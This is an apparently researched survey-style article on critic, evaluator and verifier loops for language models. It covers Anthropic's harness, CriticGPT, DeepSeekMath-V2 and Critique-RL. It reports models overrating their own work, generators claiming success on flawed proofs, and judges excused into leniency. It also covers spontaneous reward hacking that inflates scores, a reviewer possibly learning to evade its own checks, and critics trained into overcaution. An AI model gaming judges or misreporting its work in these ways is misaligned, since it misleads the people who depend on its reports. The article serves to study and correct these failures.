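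Yen and colleagues then simulated choosing a model, using ten HumanEval Pro problems to pick it and other problems to test it. On average, the model picked for its results on independent attempts solved 70.8% of the new problems with feedback, and the one picked for its results on three attempts with feedback solved 96.8%. This comparison covered only four models and 40 problems. The feedback gave details of failed tests, which can include the expected output, so the models may have fitted some of the successful programs to the tests.

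## A GAN-inspired pair that builds software: Anthropic's generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a critique loop that builds websites and whole applications over several hours. He cites GANs as the inspiration in his report, *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*. The loop pairs a generator with a critic, which he calls an evaluator. Both are agents, meaning language models that a program runs repeatedly with tools such as a code editor or a browser. That program, including its prompts and its rules for which agent works when, is the harness.

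He separated the two roles because Claude tended to praise its own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. A separate evaluator was lenient too, but he found it much easier to make it sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

### Grading a web page

For web design, the evaluator scored each page on four criteria:

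- Design quality: whether colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- Originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices or relies on templates and habits typical of AI, such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft: spacing, contrast and the ordering of text sizes.
- Functionality: whether users can find the main actions and complete their tasks.

The first two criteria carried more weight, because Claude already did well on the others. Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator sample assessments with detailed scores, to bring its judgement closer to his own. Before scoring, the evaluator used Playwright, a browser-control tool, to open the live page, move around it and take screenshots. It then wrote a critique, and the generator either refined the design or started again. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours.

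In one run, the generator refined a dark-themed landing page for an invented Dutch art museum over nine rounds. In the tenth, it discarded the page and built a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls and doorways to other galleries. Scores generally rose over a run and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one.

The generator's prompt also contained the four criteria, and even before any critique, its first drafts were better than pages from a plain prompt. Huang and colleagues had found a similar effect in the word-list task, where a clearer first instruction improved the results more than the loop did.

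*Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (Sansford, Law and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar loop on 600 requests for web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticised an image of each page, and the generating model turned that critique into advice about the code. A model judge then scored the pages from 1 to 10.

| Generator | First draft | Round 1 | Round 3 | Best round | Tokens, first draft | Tokens, three rounds |
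|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.24 | 5.56 | 5.69 | 6.17 | 2,571 | 45,808 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.44 | 7.71 | 7.86 | 8.16 | 6,753 | 124,599 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.58 | 7.96 | 8.05 | 8.40 | 6,446 | 131,550 |

Distill-Qwen-14B scored only 5.32 when it revised its page without a critique, so the critique helped. However, the critic was a much stronger model than Distill-Qwen-14B, and the experiment did not compare the loop with several pages generated from scratch using the same amount of computation. The best round's score is also inflated, because the round was chosen using the same judge's scores. That judge agreed with human preferences in 69.5% of cases.

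### From a page to an application

To build applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The specification left out technical details because a mistake in them would have spread to everything built later. The generator then worked in sprints, one feature at a time.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on what "done" meant. For the level editor in a program for making video games, the resulting contract had 27 criteria. One criterion, described in *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* (Phoenix, 2026), was that dragging the mouse should fill a rectangle with the selected tile. The evaluator tried this in the running program, found that it failed and identified the line of code responsible.

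The evaluator also graded each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below its hard threshold, the sprint failed and went back to the generator with detailed feedback.

Rajasekaran gave the same request for a game maker to this harness and to a single agent. Later he used a simplified harness to build a music program. Phoenix reproduces the times and costs.

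| Run | Model | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, single agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Game maker, full harness | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 |
| Music program, simplified harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The game maker built by the single agent looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the keyboard. In the version built by the harness, the characters moved, but one overlapped a platform after a jump and a wall blocked the way through a level. The evaluator found bugs including a faulty delete key and a server error that unit tests had missed, according to AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026), a write-up of a talk by two Anthropic employees.

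This comparison uses only one run of each system, and the person who built the harness judged both. It also doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the planner had turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, far more than the single agent attempted. The single agent had a smaller budget too, and a user could have run it 22 times for $200. If each run had a 10% chance of producing a playable game, the chance of getting at least one would be 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Somebody would still have to play the games to find the good one, so an evaluator might be useful just for choosing. A single agent with firm instructions to play its own game would have been another informative comparison.

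### Excusing the faults it finds

At first, the evaluator would identify real faults, rate them unimportant and approve the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and revised its prompt to correct them. After several rounds, he found its grading reasonable, but it still missed small layout problems and bugs in features that took several steps to reach.

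Larger studies find the same leniency. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of recordings of agents operating computers, and compared their verdicts with human ones. On the 284 hardest recordings, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52% of the time. Judges accepted failed runs that the agent had declared a success far more often than they rejected successful runs. The judges included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the problem persists in models newer than those Rajasekaran used. Using a panel of judges is only a partial remedy, since *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that ordinary voting does not overcome a bias the judges share.

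Operating the page seems a natural cure, but it brings errors of its own. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, compared model judges with experts on 654 pairs of web applications. The best model agreed with the experts in 70.3% of cases and human judges in 84.6%. An agent that operated the pages reached only 60.6%. On a separate set of 502 checks of single features, its errors differed from those of GPT-4.1, which read only the code:

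| Judge | Accepted features that worked (%) | Working features accepted (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent operating the page | 82.4 | 70.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4.1 reading the code | 72.1 | 90.0 | 75.1 |

The agent accepted fewer broken features, but it rejected nearly a third of the working ones, often because it could not carry out the test. In a critique loop, such a rejection makes the generator try to repair something that already works. Newer agents probably handle a browser better. Li and colleagues also found that judges' agreement with experts was about eight points higher when they compared two pages than when they scored each page alone. Rajasekaran's evaluator scored each page alone.

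Tuning by hand may also overfit the evaluator to the cases its tuner has read. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge of code reviews on 15 examples until it agreed with human labels on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it agreed on 51.9% of the full set of 54. Rajasekaran doesn't report an agreement rate for new cases.

### Scores that rise without better work

Reward hacking can also happen without training, when a generator revises its work to satisfy a lenient judge. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with 23 college application essays. For five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback, and another copy rewrote the essay. Three human annotators graded every version by the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions.

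With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving in both sets of scores. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop rather than simply from using a model as a judge.

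When the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but human scores rose towards the end.

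Later studies find similar gaps in other settings. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a system that repeatedly rewrote a prompt to raise its score from a model judge. The new prompt filled every explanation with words the judge scored highly, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Running the program does not always prevent this problem either. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026), agents tried to improve code using measured results. The measured score improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another.

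These results make the evaluator's rising scores weak evidence that the web pages improved. Rajasekaran's preference for some middle rounds is consistent with this, though his taste could simply differ from the rubric. The Anthropic team did keep the generator's and evaluator's histories separate. According to AI Engineer, the team tried showing the evaluator the generator's working but preferred a short structured handoff, because the generator's mistaken confidence could carry over to the evaluator.

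### How much of a GAN remains

The harness shares little with a GAN beyond the division of roles. No weights change during a run. The agents cooperate, since they agree on the contract and the generator succeeds by meeting the evaluator's requirements. The evaluator receives no reward for finding faults or for being right. The closest equivalent to training it is a person rewriting its prompt between runs.

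The evaluator can check some things by running the program, such as whether the arrow keys move a character. On questions of taste, it depends on Rajasekaran's scored examples and corrections, which play a role somewhat like that of a GAN's real data. But a GAN's discriminator learns to recognise that data, while this evaluator applies a written rubric and can reward a page unlike any example, such as the museum's three-dimensional room.

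Both were missing for the music program. The evaluator could set the tempo and lay down a melody, and it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. But Claude cannot hear, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the music was any good, and people who listened to it thought it was poor.

### When an evaluator is worth its cost

Evaluation probably made up about 8% of the $124.70 spent on the music program. The first evaluation cost $3.24 and took nine minutes. The planner and three rounds of building account for all but $7.15 of the rest, and that $7.15 presumably paid for two more evaluations. The two rounds of building that followed the evaluator's criticism cost more, at $42.77.

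With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and ran the evaluator only after a complete build. He found that the evaluator was no longer necessary for tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still caught missing features in harder ones.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, measured this trade-off on simulated customer-service tasks. After each task, a verifier read the last few messages and either released or withheld the result. It withheld 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). They calculate the loss L* per wrongly accepted result at which an addition to a harness breaks even:

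L* = (ΔC − VΔP) / ΔF

Here ΔC is the added cost per task, V is the value of a success, ΔP is the rise in the success rate, and ΔF is the fall in the rate of wrongly accepted results. A verifier that acts only at the end cannot change the success rate, so ΔP is zero. This verifier cost less than a cent per task and cut wrong acceptances by 36 percentage points, so the break-even loss per wrong acceptance is less than three cents.

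The formula puts no price on correct results that the verifier withholds. Suppose each of those costs W, and a share p of all results is correct. Ignoring the small cost of the check, the verifier is then worth using if

L/W > (0.17/0.61) × p/(1 − p)

When 40% of results are correct, as in this sample, the verifier is worth using if a wrong acceptance is at least about a fifth as bad as withholding a correct result. That threshold rises to about 2.5 times as bad when 90% are correct, and about 28 times when 99% are. The calculation assumes that the verifier's error rates stay the same, although a stronger generator's mistakes may be harder to spot. In Rajasekaran's harness, a false alarm leads to another round of building instead of a lost result, so W is the cost of that round plus any damage it does.

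## Critics trained on human labels: CriticGPT and DeepSeekMath-V2

Rajasekaran corrected his evaluator by rewriting its prompt when he disagreed with its verdicts. Human judgement can also change a critic's weights. People label examples of work or criticism as good or bad, and reinforcement learning rewards the critic for agreeing with the labels. The labels are a grounding signal during training, and the finished critic works without them. OpenAI trained a critic this way for computer code in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did so for mathematical proofs in 2025.

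### Planting bugs to train a critic

OpenAI designed CriticGPT to help people rather than to exchange messages with a generator. ChatGPT was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid contractors compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score higher on that reward model. If contractors overlook a mistake, the training rewards it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found many more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues moved to harder material. They trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to quote passages from a programming answer and comment on what is wrong with each.

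Most of the training data came from the following procedure.

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and inserts a subtle bug. In one illustration, a function that should return n separate empty lists instead returns n references to the same list, so a change to one changes them all.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code and checks that at least one of three sampled critiques misses the bug.
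4. The contractor ranks four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on their own description. They also rate whether each critique caught the bug, missed other serious problems, or included trivial or invented ones.
5. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well on it.

Planting bugs made the rankings more reliable because contractors then knew at least one fault for certain. With ordinary answers, they often disagreed about which critique was better, and they could struggle to tell whether an obscure complaint was true or whether every critique had missed something important. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, although GPT-4 judged that comparison.

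Step 3 makes this adversarial training in the sense of Mądry and colleagues, because contractors search for inputs that make the model fail. Unlike the altered pictures in Mądry and colleagues' work, which kept their old labels, an altered program gets a new label, which the contractor knows because they broke the program on purpose.

The search was also fairly mild. If a critic catches a bug 80% of the time and the three samples are independent, at least one will miss it with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so about half of such bugs would pass the filter. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule and updated the contractors' critic only twice, but they say the procedure made the bugs noticeably subtler. Unlike a GAN-like design, it did not train a second network to deceive the critic.

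The CriticGPT researchers trained classifiers to recognise tampered code, mainly to check that the planted bugs left no obvious traces. These classifiers, called discriminators, have a task similar to that of a GAN's discriminator, but their scores were not used to train a generator. Small discriminators did poorly. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

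### Missed bugs and invented ones

Contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. The table gives the results for naturally occurring bugs, which an earlier contractor had found in ChatGPT's code.

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | First one preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or an unaided contractor | 62.8 |
| Contractor with CriticGPT or an unaided contractor | 60.4 |
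| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7 |

Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones on planted bugs more than 80% of the time. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the human reviewers, according to a chart that gives no exact rates. The reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliar libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They don't claim that the critic would beat the best available programmers.

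Tests on planted bugs favour CriticGPT because it trained on similar bugs. On natural bugs, the version with only reinforcement learning could write less comprehensive critiques than ChatGPT. It had learned to omit types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, although it made fewer false claims.

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. The full version of CriticGPT lets its users adjust this balance. For each answer, it searches over 28 sampled critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

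reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 with two comments and another scores 1.5 with five. With λ = 0.1, the shorter critique wins 2.2 to 2.0, but with λ = 0.3, the longer one wins 3.0 to 2.6. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance is best for training a generator.

Contractors working with CriticGPT handled the trade-off better than the model alone. They started from its critique and could edit it, often removing comments and less often adding any. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors. They included invented or trivial problems less often than CriticGPT's critiques did, but more often than those of unaided contractors. Some invented problems still got past the contractors, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that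 trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading such problems.

CriticGPT also found mistakes in existing training data, most of it unrelated to code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second review using the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of the answers, both methods would have found problems in 6% of the whole set, though the flags would still show reviewers where to look.

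The project aimed to train a better generator, but the experiments did not test whether the critic helps do this. McAleese and colleagues considered that test too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data. They also noted that a critic could add its own consistent biases to the labels.

### Checking proofs without an answer key

In mathematics, a program can compare a final answer with a known one, but a right answer may rest on wrong reasoning, and many theorems have no short answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to judge proofs written in ordinary language. It lists the faults in a proof and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

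To get training data, they collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs with an existing DeepSeek model, and had mathematicians score a sample. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier's reward is

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise.

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier can invent faults and still get it. If an expert gives a proof 0 because it assumes its conclusion, a verifier that also gives 0 but cites a nonexistent algebra mistake gets the full reward. A generator that relied on this criticism would change a correct step and leave the real gap unfixed.

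Shao and colleagues added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians rated the verifier's written analyses on whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions became a third factor in the verifier's reward. The second model's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. Because this model's ratings were also part of the reward, some of the rise may reflect analyses that suit the model rather than better criticism. Further training then combined verification and meta-verification in one model.

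### Rewarding a generator for admitting its faults

The generator's first reward was the verifier's score for its proof. Shao and colleagues found that this wasn't enough for self-correction. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to write an honest assessment as well, with the reward

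R = R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score)

The assessment score is high if the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the faults it reports are real. The next table applies the formula, assuming the format is right and the description of the faults gets full marks.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
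| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof fails, a generator that admits the failure earns 0.24, and one that claims success earns nothing. The best strategy is still to find and repair the faults before finishing. But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier even when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier overlooks a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1, a generator that admits the flaw and scores itself 0 gets at most 0.76, while one that claims a perfect proof gets 1.

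### Making new labels as the generator improves

As the generator gets better, its mistakes become harder to spot, and a verifier trained on older proofs may miss them. Shao and colleagues therefore alternated between training for proof generation and training for proof verification.

1. Train the verifier on labelled proofs.
2. Start the generator from the verifier's weights and train it to write and assess proofs.
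3. Collect the generator's new proofs, including ones on which a single verification may fail, and label them.
4. Combine the proof-writing and verifying abilities in one model by fine-tuning it on selected outputs, and start the next verifier from that model.

At first, people did the labelling in the third step, with several verifier analyses to help them. They were later replaced by an automatic procedure, in which the verifier analyses each proof n times. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, m further checks vote on whether the fault is real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is upheld, the proof gets a score of 1. Otherwise, it is discarded or goes to an expert for labelling.

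Repetition helps with faults that the verifier detects only sometimes. If one analysis detects a fault with probability 0.2, at least one of 16 independent analyses will detect it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. Repetition also increases false alarms. If one analysis in ten reports a nonexistent fault in a correct proof, 81% of correct proofs will receive at least one false report in 16 attempts, so the procedure needs the second check. Repetition doesn't help with faults that the verifier never detects. A proof with only such faults gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to approve it.

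In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they don't give the rate of agreement.

The generator and verifier are trained together, but their objectives are not opposed as they are in a GAN. The generator is rewarded when the verifier approves its proof, and the verifier gets no reward for rejecting a good one.

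### Competition results and the value of more rounds

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported faults, and wrote a revision for every pair, or 512 revisions per round. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the proof with the highest score.

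| Competition | Fully solved | Points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3 |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8 |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3 |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. For every problem the model fully solved, its proof had passed the 64 checks, and for the others it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. Because people did the final grading, these results are better evidence for the verifier than its own ratings are. They don't show how much of the performance came from criticism, because the search also generated thousands of proofs.

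A separate test varied only the number of rounds, on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, the model independently started 32 proofs and revised each one up to seven times, stopping early if it gave itself a perfect score. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit on rounds increased, and the proofs that the model rated highest were clearly better than the average. Shao and colleagues show both gains only in a chart, and the scores come from their own verifier, whose judgements were also used to train the generator. The test did not compare revising proofs with generating fresh ones using the same total compute.

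DeepSeekMath-V2 had no outside check during this test, so it was using a form of intrinsic self-correction, which had made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at reasoning in 2023. Unlike those models, it had already been trained on expert labels to recognise faulty proofs.

### What the labels buy and what they cost

In both projects, people did an easier task than the one the critic had to learn, which is how a critic can learn from people and still find more faults than they do. A contractor who has planted a bug can tell whether a critique mentions it, even if they couldn't find such bugs unaided. Shao and colleagues consider it easier to check a reported fault than to find one from scratch.

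Labelers who plant a bug in code can be almost certain of that one fault, but planted bugs differ from a model's natural mistakes. Scores for real proofs cover the generator's actual mistakes, but they require experts who can find those mistakes, which takes longer as the mistakes get subtler. CriticGPT's training data also took a lot of work. The paper's statistics on text length imply that people wrote about 7,300 of the critiques in it, then ranked them against the models' critiques. Shao and colleagues don't say how many proofs their experts scored.

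Automatic labelling can reduce the human work needed after people have supplied a starting set of labels. For code, McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, which might make the bugs more like natural errors. A person or a test would still need to confirm that each change broke the program. DeepSeek's automatic labels depended on a verifier and a second check, both of which started from expert judgements. The results support two rounds without new human labels, but not an unlimited number.

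Critics can also learn from whether a revised answer is correct, which avoids human rankings but needs tasks with checkable answers.

### Reviewers of code that people can no longer check

McAleese and colleagues tested an early version of the critic on work that labellers could not judge, and its critiques gave them no significant help. Contractors saw pairs of solutions to difficult competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running the code. One possible reason the critiques did not help is that finding a passing solution had taken many samples, while each critique was a single attempt.

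*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI report on a later code reviewer, states that CriticGPT proved unsuitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw only a question and a short answer. In tests, GPT-5 found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when given these abilities, and special training improved the results further.

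The newer reviewer accepts some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues value a comment as

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes one minute, a false alarm wastes two more, and missing a real bug wastes ten. A comment is then worth making if it is more than 25% likely to be right. If missing the bug would waste only two minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. One proposal is to use a more sensitive critic when training a generator, since no programmer has to read the false alarms. But a generator that learns to please such a critic may become overcautious, so the proposal also calls for separate critics for training generators and for helping programmers.

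The reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Authors' responses are labels produced during ordinary work, although acting on a comment doesn't prove that it was right.

Labels of this kind cover only the problems people notice. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less computation, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test set contained only problems people had already identified, so it could not show whether any new complaint was correct. The generator and reviewer are also the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues have no direct way to measure whether it is learning to evade its own checks. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz calls the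 point at which models write more code than people can reliably verify the "oh no zone".

Yang and colleagues describe a related limit in their survey of self-improvement, where human feedback may stop being informative as models approach human ability in a field. Opinions differ on how close coding is to that point. Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can take less work than writing it, because one well-chosen test may be enough to reject a change. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, argues that reliably verifying a coding agent's work is now harder than producing it. Both can be true, because rejecting a program requires finding only one fault, while accepting it requires confidence that it does everything the user intended.

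## Critics rewarded when the revision succeeds

When a program can check a task's answers, developers can train a critic without the human labels used for CriticGPT and DeepSeekMath-V2. The critic comments on a draft, the generator revises it, and the critic earns a reward if the revision is correct. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics critics this way in *Critique-RL* and found a flaw in the reward.

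The generator and critic start from the same model, Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The generator is first fine-tuned on 21,973 worked solutions and 12,000 revisions, and the critic on 6,000 critiques. Reinforcement learning then changes only the critic's weights. The answer key is needed only for training, so at test time the critic receives just the problem and the draft.

### What the simplest reward leaves out

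Xi and colleagues tried three rewards on GSM8K:

- 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- The revised answer's score minus the draft's score.
- 1 if a wrong draft becomes right, 0.2 if a right draft stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious. It learned to leave correct drafts alone, but its critiques led to few additional repairs of wrong ones. The similar effects of these rewards make sense, because a given draft's score is constant and both rewards therefore rank critiques of that draft in the same order. The third reward led to more repairs but also to more damage. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of draft, correct or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

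None of these rewards depends on the critic's verdict. A critic that rejects a wrong draft but suggests a useless fix earns 0, the same as one that approves the draft. A critic that rejects a correct draft loses nothing if the generator ignores it.

A short calculation suggests why the critics erred in opposite directions. Suppose an objection repairs a wrong draft with probability r and spoils a right one with probability h, while approval changes nothing. If the draft is right with probability q, objecting earns more than approving under the first reward only if

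r/h > q/(1 − q)

This is the condition for a useful round of self-correction. The 3B generator gets 66% of GSM8K right at first, so a critic that can't tell right from wrong should object only if repair is about twice as likely as damage. The third reward multiplies the threshold for this ratio by 0.2, to about 0.4, so the same critic should object even if damage is twice as likely as repair.

### Verdicts first, then revisions

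Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. The first ignores revision and maximises the average of

r_dis − β·KL(fine-tuned critic, current critic)

where r_dis is 1 if the verdict on the draft is correct and 0 otherwise. The KL term measures how far the critic's distribution of critiques has moved from its starting point, and subtracting it keeps training stable. The second stage maximises the average of

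r_refine + β₁·r_dis − β₂·KL(stage-one critic, current critic)

where r_refine is 1 if the revised answer is right. The other two terms preserve what the critic learned in the first stage. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix. The table uses 0.2 and leaves out the KL term.

| Draft | Verdict | Revision | r_refine alone | With verdict reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 1.2 |
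| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | 1 | 1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 |

Xi and colleagues compared this critic with one that was only fine-tuned and one trained with the method from CTRL, an earlier system that rewards a critic only when the revision succeeds. "Verdicts" is the share of drafts the critic judged correctly.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH | MATH verdicts | GSM8K | GSM8K verdicts | AQuA |
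|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, no critic | 36.9 | – | 66.0 | – | 50.0 |
| 3B, fine-tuned critic | 44.2 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 76.3 | 46.5 |
| 3B, CTRL method | 46.1 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 76.7 | 53.5 |
| 3B, Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 75.9 | 87.4 | 56.7 |
| 7B, no critic | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – | 63.4 |
| 7B, fine-tuned critic | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 59.5 |
| 7B, CTRL method | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 65.0 |
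| 7B, Critique-RL | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 65.8 |

The gain in verdict accuracy is larger than it looks. Since 63.1% of the 3B model's drafts on MATH are wrong, a critic that rejected every draft would score 63.1%, and the fine-tuned critic does only slightly better. Reinforcement learning contributes less to the gain in answer accuracy. On MATH, the fine-tuned 3B critic accounts for 7.3 of the 11.7 points before reinforcement learning.

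Both stages of the method contribute to its MATH score, which falls by 1.0 point without the first and by 2.7 points without the second. Keeping both but removing the verdict reward and the KL term from the second stage lowers the score by 1.3 points.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used a similar pair of rewards in *RefCritic*, and their results show why accurate verdicts aren't enough. Fine-tuning a 14B critic raised its verdict accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critiques often located an error without explaining how to fix it. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone brought accuracy after revision to 18.5%, and adding the revision reward brought it to 21.2%. With a reasoning model, the revision reward raised accuracy after revision by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 but lowered it by 0.7 points on AIME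 2024.

### More rounds of training and revision

Xi and colleagues then ran both stages a second time with Qwen2.5-3B on MATH.

| Critic after | Revised answers right (%) | Verdicts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| Iteration 1, stage 1 | 45.9 | 78.7 |
| Iteration 1, stage 2 | 48.6 | 82.8 |
| Iteration 2, stage 1 | 49.5 | 85.0 |
| Iteration 2, stage 2 | 51.0 | 86.5 |

The generator stays the same, so the whole rise comes from the critic. Part of the rise may reflect longer training, because accuracy was still rising when the first iteration ended. A chart also shows the 3B model's accuracy rising with each round of critique and revision at test time.

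The method keeps its advantage when the comparison accounts for its extra computation. On MATH, a vote over four revised answers from the 7B pair was right 65.9% of the time. Producing those answers takes 12 model outputs, counting drafts and critiques. Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B generator directly on right answers, with no critic, and a vote over 12 of its answers was right 56.8% of the time.

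### A critic for code

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CTRL for programming problems. The generator and the critic both start from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and again only the critic learns. In the first stage, the model writes critiques with access to test results, such as the input that made a program fail. The critic then trains on these critiques with the test results removed from its prompt. In the second stage, it writes eight critiques of the same program, and the generator revises the program once for each. If R is 1 for a revision that passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, each critique's advantage is

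A = (R − mean of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight)

Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight revisions pass or all fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the generator's first programs passed 7.9% of the time. One round with the trained critic raised this to 11.8%. An untrained critic achieved the same result when given the test results. Without them, the untrained critic reached 8.4%, and GPT-4o as the critic reached 10.7%. Five rounds with the trained critic gave 16.2%. Gains on two other benchmarks were smaller, about one to three points.

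Fine-tuning raised a combined score for the critic's verdicts from 61.2 to 68.6. Reinforcement learning added only half a point, which supports the diagnosis in *Critique-RL*. But it did make critiques safer, reducing the share of all programs that went from passing to failing after one round from 3.0% to 0.9%.

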